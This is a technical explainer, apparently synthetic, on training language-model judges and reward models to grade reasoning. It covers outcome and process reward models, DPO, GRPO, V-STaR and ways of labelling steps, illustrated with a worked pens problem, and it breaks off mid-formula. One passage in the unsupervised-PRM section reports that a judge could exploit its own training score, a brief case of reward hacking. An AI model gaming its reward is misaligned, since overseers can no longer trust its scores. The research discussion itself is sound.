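# Training language models to judge reasoning, and learning from wrong solutions

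## Background: reasoning traces, graders and two ways to use a wrong solution

Training a language model to judge reasoning means teaching it to grade solutions that another model writes. Researchers can use the grades to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, or to further train the model that made the attempts. Most experiments use mathematics and programming problems because a simple program can often check the results, which lets researchers find out how good the grades are.

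The *solver* is the model that writes solutions; papers also call it the policy or the generator. A *judge* is a language model that grades a solution. Any general-purpose model can act as one when prompted. A *trained judge* has had extra training (fine-tuning) in grading, and papers often call it a verifier or a reward model.

### Reasoning traces and repeated sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software draws one of them. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training a solver means raising or lowering these probabilities.

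A solver normally writes out intermediate steps, called its *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before answering. Its accuracy depends heavily on these steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer without writing out steps.

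Because sampling is random, a solver given the same problem twice will usually write two different solutions. Researchers use this variation by sampling many solutions to each problem. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the reinforcement learning method GRPO, sampled 64. Such a batch contains both right and wrong solutions unless the problem is very easy or very hard for the solver.

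### Four solutions to one problem

Suppose pens cost £2 for three, and the question is what twelve cost. A solver writes four solutions.

| Solution | Steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2, and 4 × 2 = 8. | £8 |
| B | Twelve pens make four groups of three. Take the four groups from the twelve: 12 − 4 = 8. | £8 |
| C | Twelve pens make four groups of three, and 4 × 3 = 12. | £12 |
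| D | Fountain pens need more care than ballpoints. | none |

Solution A is right. B gets the right number through a meaningless operation, since subtracting a number of groups from a number of pens does not give a price. C is a *near miss*, a wrong solution that is plausible and close to a right one. It sets up the groups correctly but then multiplies by the size of a group instead of its price. D is irrelevant text.

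An *outcome label* marks a whole solution as right or wrong. It usually comes from comparing the final answer with a stored reference answer or, for code, from running the program against a set of tests. Solutions labelled right are *positive examples*, and those labelled wrong are *negative examples*. In the pens problem, A and B are positive, and C and D are negative.

A *step label* marks a single step as right or wrong, and somebody has to read the trace to assign it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to point to the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every earlier step counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. By this rule, B and C each have a correct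 first step and an incorrect second one.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave their annotators a third option, "neutral", for steps that are subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, which few groups can afford to do. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. On difficult material, they may not be reliable either. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had six annotators mark model-written solutions to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

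### What a final-answer check lets through

A final-answer check passes both A and B. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their "correct" training solutions would rest on flawed reasoning. The proportion depends on the solver and the problems. Uesato and colleagues examined a solver trained using only final answers, and found at least one wrong step in about 20% of its solutions that reached the right answer. That estimate is uncertain, falling to 8% if both annotators had to see the error and rising to 32% if one was enough.

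Much stronger solvers still make errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (about one in six) contained an error. They counted any false claim as an error, whether or not the conclusion depended on it, so not all 24 are as bad as B.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call B's fault a numerical coincidence. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, they sorted the flaws in a small model's right-answer solutions into six types. Of 131 flaws, 22 were numerical coincidences. Their example is reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The most common type, with 34 cases, was applying a transformation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out zero. Another 21 were "miracle steps",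 where the right expression appears with no derivation.

The same group then gave larger models 32 questions on which the small model's reasoning had been unsound every time it answered correctly. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. Questions chosen this way overstate the usual rate, but the results show that larger models have the same fault.

Many tasks have no final answer to check. Proofs are the clearest example, because the question already states the conclusion and a bad proof can end on the same line as a good one. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also list creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions between an agent and its environment. Lightman and colleagues observe that without an easy answer to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for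 its first mistake. People can do that for a few thousand solutions, but training runs produce far more and the traces keep getting longer, so researchers want language models to do the judging.

### Three forms of judging

A judge can score one solution at a time. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this pointwise judging and writes it as $R(p,\tau)=r$, where $p$ is a problem, $\tau$ is a solution and $r$ is a number. The number may be the probability that the solution is right or a mark on a scale. In one early prompt, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge compares the response with a reference answer, corrects any mistakes in the response and then rates it from 1 to 10. Such scores suit work where the absolute mark matters. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses them to grade students' written mathematics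 against a rubric, with partial credit for incomplete arguments.

Pairwise judging compares two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one. It can distinguish between solutions with the same outcome label. A prompt in *The Weakest Link* (2026) states that both responses reach the correct answer and asks the judge to compare their rigour, clarity and completeness, with a tie allowed. A competent judge should pick solution A of the pens problem over solution B.

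There is some evidence that models compare more reliably than they score. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges both ways on descriptions of play in a lander game, and both were more accurate when comparing, partly because scoring produced more ties. One judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half the pairs implied by its scores were ties; when it ranked the same descriptions, under 3% were. Judging proofs is a very different task, so the size of the advantage may not carry over. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), another survey, notes that comparison is also slow with many candidates. A hundred solutions make 4,950 pairs, although a knockout tournament needs only 99 comparisons.

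In the remaining form, the judge marks each step. On solution C, it should accept the four groups and reject the multiplication, which shows the reader where the argument went wrong. Lightman and colleagues multiply the judge's probabilities for the individual steps to get a single score, the probability that every step is right. In any of these forms, the judge may give its verdict immediately or write an analysis first.

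### Imitating only the right solutions

The simplest way to train a solver is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the solver learns to imitate example texts. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an example solution of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before that. The solver $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$ and gives the next token of the example probability $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples. The loss falls as the solver gives the example a higher probability, but it has no term for text the solver should avoid.

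Human-written solutions are scarce, so researchers turned to solutions written by the solver itself. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the solver writes a trace and an answer for every training problem. A check keeps the solutions with the right answer, and the original model is fine-tuned on them to produce the next solver. This repeats, starting from the original model each round, until accuracy stops rising. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

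The loop depends on traces with right answers being better traces, and B is an exception. It also gets no training signal from problems the solver fails. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the solver the correct answer as a hint, asking for a trace that leads there, and then removing the hint from the training example. A solver that had produced only C and D would be told that the answer is £8, and could as easily produce B as A. STaR remains a standard baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as one and reports that STaR's gains in accuracy often come with worse calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

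*Rejection sampling fine-tuning* filters solutions in one round, with more samples. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 solutions per problem, dropped those with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. This raised LLaMA-7B, an early open model, from 35.9% to 41.7% on GSM8K. The variety of correct solutions mattered more than their number. The 7B model wrote about 53 correct solutions per problem, about five of them distinct. The 33B model wrote 89, fewer than three of them distinct, and did not improve with this method.

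Solution B would also pass this filter. Its arithmetic is correct, since twelve minus four is eight, and its equations differ from A's, so the step that removes duplicates would keep it as another route to the answer. The filter discards C and D. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) object in *V-STaR* that this wastes a large share of the solver's output, especially on hard problems, and that the contrast between right and wrong attempts at the same problem is itself informative.

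### Learning from pairs: DPO

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses that contrast. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences between two responses to a prompt. In reasoning work the pair can come from outcome labels, with A as the preferred text, say, and C as the rejected one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big),\qquad\text{with}\quad\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

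- $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") text and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") text.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy that is usually the model as it stood after SFT.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
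- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the method ties the model to the reference.

The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely the text $y$ is under the model being trained than under the reference model. At the start the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of A by 1 and lowers that of C by 1. The term in brackets is then 0.2, $\sigma(0.2)$ is about 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.60.

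The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which supposes that each text has a hidden quality score $r$ and that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The older procedure fitted a separate reward model to estimate $r$ and then trained the language model to maximise it, with a penalty for straying from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues worked backwards from the solution of that second problem. For the best possible $\pi$ under the penalty, the score must equal

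$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the problem only. It is expensive to compute, but it is the same for both texts, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, and nobody has to fit a reward model.

Each update pushes the model to make the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two texts, so it can also fall while both become less likely, a failure that matters a good deal for reasoning.

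### Learning from a group: GRPO

DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, trains on a stored set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the solver generates new solutions during training and is updated using their rewards. *DeepSeekMath* introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) for this kind of training, and Yang and colleagues still describe it as widely used in 2026.

For each problem the current solver samples a group of $G$ solutions. A final-answer check or a judge gives each one a reward $r_i$. The method then computes how far each reward stands above or below the rest of the group:

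$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The *advantage* of solution $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token of the solution receives the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping, a limit on the size of each change, keeps one batch from moving the solver too far, and the original version of GRPO adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. GRPO mainly saves memory compared with PPO, the method it replaced, because it uses the group average as its baseline, while PPO estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the solver.

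If we group the four pen solutions and reward them by final answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. Training therefore reinforces B as strongly as A, despite B's faulty reasoning, and penalizes a near miss as much as irrelevant text. If a judge had checked the steps and rejected B, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. A's advantage would rise to about +1.73, and the other three would each get about −0.58.

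When every solution in a group earns the same reward, the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes all the advantages zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong solution. Either way, the solver learns nothing from a problem it always fails, as in STaR without hints.

### Counting successes over several attempts

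Accuracy on a single attempt says little about what a solver can reach with more. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is right. To estimate it for one problem, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number $n$ of samples, count the $c$ right ones, and compute

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

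The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ samples that contain no correct solution. The benchmark score is the average of the result over problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 correct samples out of 200. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and the formula gives a Pass@10 of 0.948. The shortcut $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.944, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

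Pass@k counts every solution the check accepts as correct, even if its reasoning is flawed. With the four pen solutions and a final-answer check, $c$ is 2 and Pass@2 is 5/6. Counting B as wrong lowers $c$ to 1 and Pass@2 to 1/2. Mang and colleagues report a verified version of Pass@k that also requires sound steps, and for their small model it was far below the ordinary figure.

Chen and colleagues also read Pass@k as the result of letting an oracle choose among $k$ samples. *Best-of-k* is the chance that a real judge, which can make mistakes, picks a correct solution from the $k$. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one version of Codex, a model for writing code, solved 37.7% of the test problems with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among 100 samples. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability yielded 44.5%, so a better judge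 could gain up to 33 percentage points.

Hosseini and colleagues give a matching formula for best-of-k. Rank $N$ solutions by the judge's score, best first, and let $\alpha_i$ be 1 if the solution at rank $i$ is right and 0 if not, counting ranks from one. Then

$$\text{Best-of-}k=\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N-k+1}\alpha_i\binom{N-i}{k-1}\Big]\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Each binomial in the sum counts the sets of $k$ solutions in which the judge ranks solution $i$ highest. If a judge mistakenly ranks the near miss first, ordering the pen solutions C, A, B, D, its best-of-2 by final answer is 1/2, compared with a Pass@2 of 5/6.

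### Two destinations for a wrong solution

Solution C can be used to train the judge. In V-STaR, the solver learns to imitate only correct solutions, while the judge learns from both correct and wrong ones, in pairs such as A preferred over C. The solver may still write solutions like C. At test time the judge ranks the candidates and, if it has learned well, puts C below A.

The solver's own training can also use C as a text to *penalise*, that is, to make less likely. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) does this with pairs of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions and a variant of DPO. GRPO does it whenever a solution's advantage is negative.

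The loss alone does not show which of these applies, because V-STaR also trains its judge with DPO. The difference is in how the probabilities are used. V-STaR's judge never writes a solution for the user, and the probability it assigns to a text is only a score for ranking. A solver's probabilities determine what it writes next. When training lowers the probability of C, some other text must become more likely, and that text may be A or a different mistake.

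## Judges that output a score: learning from labelled right and wrong solutions

An *outcome reward model*, or outcome judge, returns one number for a whole solution, while a *process reward model*, or step judge, returns a number after every step. Researchers usually build both by adding a small output layer for the score to an ordinary language model.

### Fitting a judge to outcome labels

Much later work follows the recipe of Cobbe and colleagues. They fine-tuned a solver for two passes over the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a separate judge for one pass over the labelled solutions. They stopped training the solver early because further training made its samples too alike, and the share of problems with at least one right solution among 100 fell sharply.

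The judge outputs a probability $p(x,y)$ that solution $y$ to problem $x$ is right. Hosseini and colleagues describe this training as binary classification, for which the standard loss is cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{binary}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,z)}\big[z\log p(x,y)+(1-z)\log(1-p(x,y))\big].$$

The outcome label $z$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, so only one of the two terms counts for any given solution.

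Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to all four of the pen solutions. If the training data contain only the right solutions, A and B, the loss is −log 0.9, about 0.11, and the judge can bring it close to zero by giving every text a score near 1, regardless of its content. If the data also include the wrong solutions, C and D, the same judge has an average loss of about 1.20. The best single score for all four is then 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. To get a lower loss, the judge must base its scores on something in the text that differs between right and wrong solutions.

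The other common loss compares two solutions. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, the same model of preferences that underlies DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

Here $y^+$ is a right solution, $y^-$ is a wrong solution to the same problem, and $r$ is the judge's score. Ten right and six wrong solutions to a problem yield up to 60 pairs. A problem that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong yields no pairs and so adds nothing to the pairwise loss, although the binary loss can still use its solutions. The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for one problem doesn't change it. The scores can therefore rank solutions to that problem, but they do not estimate the chance that any of them is right.

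Cobbe and colleagues found that, with enough training problems, using the judge to choose among 100 sampled solutions helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. With few problems it did not help, probably because the judge memorised the right answers before it learned general features of sound reasoning. Two changes reduced this memorising or improved the ranking: making the judge predict the label after every token, and continuing to train it to write solutions as well as grade them.

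Some of their results suggest that the judging was shallow. A large solver with a small judge did much better than a small solver with a large judge, and the group suspected that the judge often relied on coarse cues. Accuracy also rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, because larger pools contained more wrong solutions that the judge scored highly.

### V-STaR: keeping the wrong solutions for the judge

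In 2024, V-STaR changed both the source of the judge's examples and the loss. Hosseini and colleagues first fine-tuned a base model on the original training set to produce a solver. In each round, the current solver wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, and the group labelled them right or wrong by checking the final answer or running program tests. They added the right solutions to the solver's training set and all the solutions to the judge's. They then trained the next solver by fine-tuning the original base model on the enlarged solver set. Later rounds therefore gave the judge better solutions and mistakes that were harder to spot.

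After three rounds, they trained the final judge with the DPO loss on pairs drawn from all the data collected. The judge started from the model fine-tuned on the original data, which was also the reference model. At test time, they ranked candidate solutions by the probability the judge assigned to each, without dividing by the reference model's probability.

The experiments used Llama 2 and CodeLlama, open models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. V-STaR scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher on mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher on programming than two alternatives, a STaR-style solver with no judge and a judge trained on one batch of samples from the first solver. The comparison with STaR favours V-STaR, because the STaR solver answered once while V-STaR's judge chose from 64 candidates. In a fairer test, a single-round version used 48 training samples per problem, the same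 total as V-STaR's three rounds of 16. V-STaR still did better, although a fourth round on programming problems added only 0.3 points.

V-STaR also beat majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer gives each of 20 chickens three cups of feed a day and has already handed out 15 and 25 cups. Most of the sampled solutions divided these 40 cups by the 20 chickens and answered 2. The judge picked a solution that subtracted the 40 cups from the day's total of 60 and answered 20.

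On the same training data, the DPO judge outperformed the older classifier. On grade-school mathematics, the classifier could not make good use of more than four candidates. The group trained both judges with LoRA, which makes training less demanding by keeping the original weights fixed and adjusting small added matrices. The result may therefore not hold when all the weights can change. As the DPO judge got better at ranking solutions, it soon got worse at writing them.

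To measure best-of-k, earlier work drew $k$ solutions, let the judge choose, and averaged over many repetitions. V-STaR's best-of-k formula, given earlier, replaces the repetitions with an exact count. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate it with ten candidates in order of the judge's score, with right solutions at ranks 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and $k=4$:

$$\text{Best-of-}4=\frac{\binom{9}{3}+\binom{7}{3}+\binom{6}{3}+\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{10}{4}}=\frac{84+35+20+4}{210}\approx 0.68.$$

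The correct solution at rank 8 adds nothing, because it would need three candidates below it and has only two. A random choice would be right half the time and a perfect judge 98% of the time, so this judge achieves a little over a third of the possible gain over random choice. The formula assumes no two scores are equal, but ranks 5 and 6 are tied in the example, and swapping them would raise the result to 0.71.

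### How outcome labels mislead

Solution B of the pens problem passes a final-answer check, so both losses push the judge to score it as highly as A, and the pairwise loss also pushes the judge to score it above C. A judge trained on many solutions like B may learn to accept the subtraction. This problem is worse on harder questions, where right answers more often come from flawed reasoning, according to the ProcessBench page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. ProcessBench is a collection of solutions with the first wrong step marked. The page reports flawed reasoning behind a right answer in over half of instances at the level of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

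C causes the opposite problem. The step "Twelve pens make four groups of three" appears in A, B and C, which have the labels 1, 1 and 0. A judge that predicts the outcome label after every token minimises its binary loss at that point by predicting 2/3. That is a reasonable forecast of success, but the step itself is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, call a model that makes such forecasts a value model, and reserve "process reward model" for one that assesses whether the current step is correct.

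### Where step labels come from

People can supply step labels, as they did for PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues collected. Even these labels contain errors. Pisano and Navigli (2026) note in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that annotators qualified for the project by agreeing with reference labels at least 75% of the time, so many labels could be wrong. The dataset also covers only mathematics.

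A cheaper method, made popular by the Math-Shepherd dataset, cuts the solution off after a step, has a solver continue from there several times, and counts how many continuations reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran eight continuations from each step. Their "soft" label is the share that reached the answer, and their "hard" label marks the step correct if at least one did.

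The count depends on what the solver does next, so it can be too low for a good step or too high for a bad one. A weak solver may fail from a good step, while a strong one may notice the bad multiplication in C and recover. Even if it recovers only 10% of the time, there is a $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, in which case the hard label marks the multiplication as correct. The problem is worse in solution B, where the text already contains the number 8 after the subtraction, so nearly every continuation will finish with £8 and the bad step will get a high score.

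The remaining source of labels is another language model, prompted to check each step. This model can reject B's subtraction if it detects that the units make no sense, but when it misses an error, it labels the wrong step as correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on each kind of label. They tested how often each judge picked a right answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven benchmarks, and how well it found the first wrong step in ProcessBench, scored by F1 (higher is better).

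| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Another model (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The judge trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, though it had the least training data. Its labels came from one dataset of competition problems, but it also worked well on harder problems. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 86% of the flawless solutions and found the first error in 30% of the flawed ones. For the judge trained on Qwen's continuation labels, those figures were 54% and 12%. On easy grade-school problems, however, the larger set of continuation labels gave the best results.

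Continuations and model-written labels can be compared more directly, because both used the same 860,000 solutions. PRM800K contains different problems and solutions, so its lead may not come entirely from the human labelling. The best-of-8 results show the opposite pattern, but the differences are small, and none of the four judges beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 also counts only final answers, so a judge that picks B gets full credit.

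The group then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the labelling model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A judge trained on this filtered data found errors about as well as one trained on all the model-written labels, and much better than one trained on all the continuation labels. Hard and soft labels performed alike before filtering, but hard labels did much better in a larger dataset filtered the same way.

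### Exact labels from planning puzzles

For some problems, a program can grade every step exactly. Pisano and Navigli used planning puzzles with formal rules, such as restacking blocks or moving goods between places. They generated 14,714 puzzles and had a planning program grade nearly a million possible moves. A move gets 0 if it breaks the rules, 0.25 if it makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 if the best remaining plan has to backtrack from it, 0.75 if it is legal but roundabout, and 1 if it is on an optimal plan. They used templates to turn the moves into English.

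These grades mix correctness with usefulness, since a legal move can score anything from 0.25 to 1. They still helped the judge find mistakes in mathematics. Adding them to Math-Shepherd raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.0. Adding them to PRM800K raised it only from 60.6 to 62.9, and further training of a strong judge released by Qwen raised it from 73.5 to 73.6. The benefit was greatest where the existing labels were noisiest, though part of it may have come from the larger size of the combined datasets.

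All three judges improved outside mathematics. On questions in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, the Math-Shepherd judge's average F1 rose from 4.6 to 18.4, and the PRM800K judge's rose from 27.6 to 33.5. The stiff template language is a drawback, and Pisano and Navigli recommend mixing the puzzles with more natural solutions.

### Finding the wrong step from outcome labels

Outcome labels are much easier to collect than step labels, so several groups have tried to train models to judge steps directly from outcome labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. Its judge estimates, after each step $t$, the probability $p_t$ that the solution so far contains an error. Training requires a rule for combining these estimates into one prediction that can be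 compared with the outcome label.

The obvious rule is to take the largest $p_t$. When they tried it, the judge turned into an outcome judge, giving useful values only after the last step. The last estimate has the whole solution to go on, so it can predict the label without any help from the earlier ones. Their solution is a weighted average in which more suspicious steps count for more:

$$\hat p=\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}e^{p_j/c}}.$$

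Here $T$ is the number of steps and $c$ is a positive constant. A very small $c$ brings the rule close to taking the maximum, and a very large one brings it close to a plain average. If the judge gives 0.1 and 0.9 for the two steps of solution C, $c = 1$ gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69 and a combined estimate of 0.65. With $c = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.90, and the first step has almost no weight, so it receives almost no training signal.

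Jia and colleagues trained their judges on Math-Shepherd solutions with the step labels removed. The judges averaged an F1 of 37.6 on ProcessBench with a 3-billion-parameter base model and 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 30.9 and 38.1 for the next best method of this kind. The lead with the 7-billion model is less secure, because they chose $c$ using the step labels of one of the four ProcessBench subsets, and the lead on the other three averages about one point. Other methods did better on the two hardest subsets. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their judges still do worse than those trained on human step labels.

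Solutions like B probably account for some of that gap, because they break the starting assumption by containing a wrong step but being labelled right. In another experiment, the group labelled whole solutions using PRM800K's human step labels, counting any solution with a bad step as wrong. With a well-chosen $c$, a judge trained on these labels came close to one trained on the step labels. A single label per solution can therefore teach a judge to locate errors, provided the label reflects the reasoning and not just the answer.

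### Combining scarce and plentiful labels

The weakest-link rule treats an error as permanent, but current solvers often catch their own mistakes. Suppose solution C continued: "Wait, each group costs £2, so the price is 4 × 2 = 8." The final reasoning would be sound despite the earlier slip. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, built a judge that allows for this. For each step it estimates a *break* probability $b_t$, that the step spoils reasoning that was sound until then, and a *repair* probability $m_t$, that it fixes an earlier error. The probability $g_t$ that the reasoning is sound after step $t$ is then

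$$g_t=(1-b_t)\,g_{t-1}+m_t\,(1-g_{t-1}),\qquad g_0=1.$$

If the judge is fairly sure that C's second step breaks the argument, $g_2$ might be 0.1. With a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05 for the added line, $g_3$ would be about 0.82.

Step labels train each $g_t$ directly, and an outcome label trains the last one. Because that value depends on all the earlier ones, an outcome label also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps. Gan and colleagues used only 20% of PRM800K and three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. They took the outcome labels from a collection that a language model had filtered, which should have removed some solutions like B.

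Their judge reached an F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench with both step and outcome labels, compared with 58.3 with step labels alone and 56.2 with outcome labels alone, so each kind supplied information that the other lacked. For choosing among complete solutions, outcome labels were nearly enough, with an accuracy of 74.2% against 74.4% for both kinds together. When the group prevented the outcome labels from adjusting the earlier steps, F1 fell by 4.0 points. Ruling out repairs lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, but it lowered performance by 3.3 points when the judge guided a search by scoring unfinished solutions. The judge also had few human labels for learning to estimate repairs, because the PRM800K annotators stopped at the first error.

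### Training without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither step labels nor reference answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a general-purpose language model gives to each sign. For a candidate first error at step $j$, the score is

$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. A solution with no error has a plus after every step. Suppose the model gives a plus probability of 0.9 after C's first step and 0.3 after its second. An error at step 2 then has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, no error has 0.27, and an error at step 1 has 0.10.

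The unlabelled method gets better results from the same model by scoring several solutions together. The model reads them in one long text with proposed error positions marked, so each marked solution serves as an example for the next. Reinforcement learning then trains a judge, built on the same model, to propose positions that score well as a set. The judge could exploit this score, which can become very high when every solution has the same proposed position, so the method needed a correction. Once trained, the judge reads one solution at a time.

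With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, F1 on the four ProcessBench subsets was 8.5 to 13.3 points higher than when the same model scored each solution separately without the training. The gains were largest on the two subsets with the hardest problems, where F1 rose from 29.4 to 42.7 and from 26.6 to 39.8. The average F1 across the four subsets, about 48, is still well below that of the best judges trained with labels.

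Gadetsky and colleagues found almost no difference between judges trained with and without labels when the judges chose among eight solutions. Their label-free judge averaged 60.1% on three benchmarks, and nine judges trained with labels scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. That is encouraging for fields with no answer key, but it also suggests that this test cannot separate judges that find errors well from mediocre ones. The label-free training has no outside check, so nothing in it will correct the judge if the underlying model accepts B's subtraction.

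### Judges that report their own reliability

All these judges output only a score, with no indication of how reliable it is. When the training labels come from continuations, part of the uncertainty is sampling noise. If the true chance of success from some step is 0.75, the share of successes among 16 continuations will typically be off by about 0.11. A standard step judge is trained on that share as if it were exact.

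Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a judge to predict a range of plausible success rates. It outputs a mean $\mu$, which serves as the ordinary score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the judge is confident. Together they define a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Training maximises the probability of the observed count of $K$ successes in $N$ continuations:

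$$P(K\mid N)=\binom{N}{K}\frac{B\big(K+\mu\kappa,\;N-K+(1-\mu)\kappa\big)}{B\big(\mu\kappa,\;(1-\mu)\kappa\big)},$$

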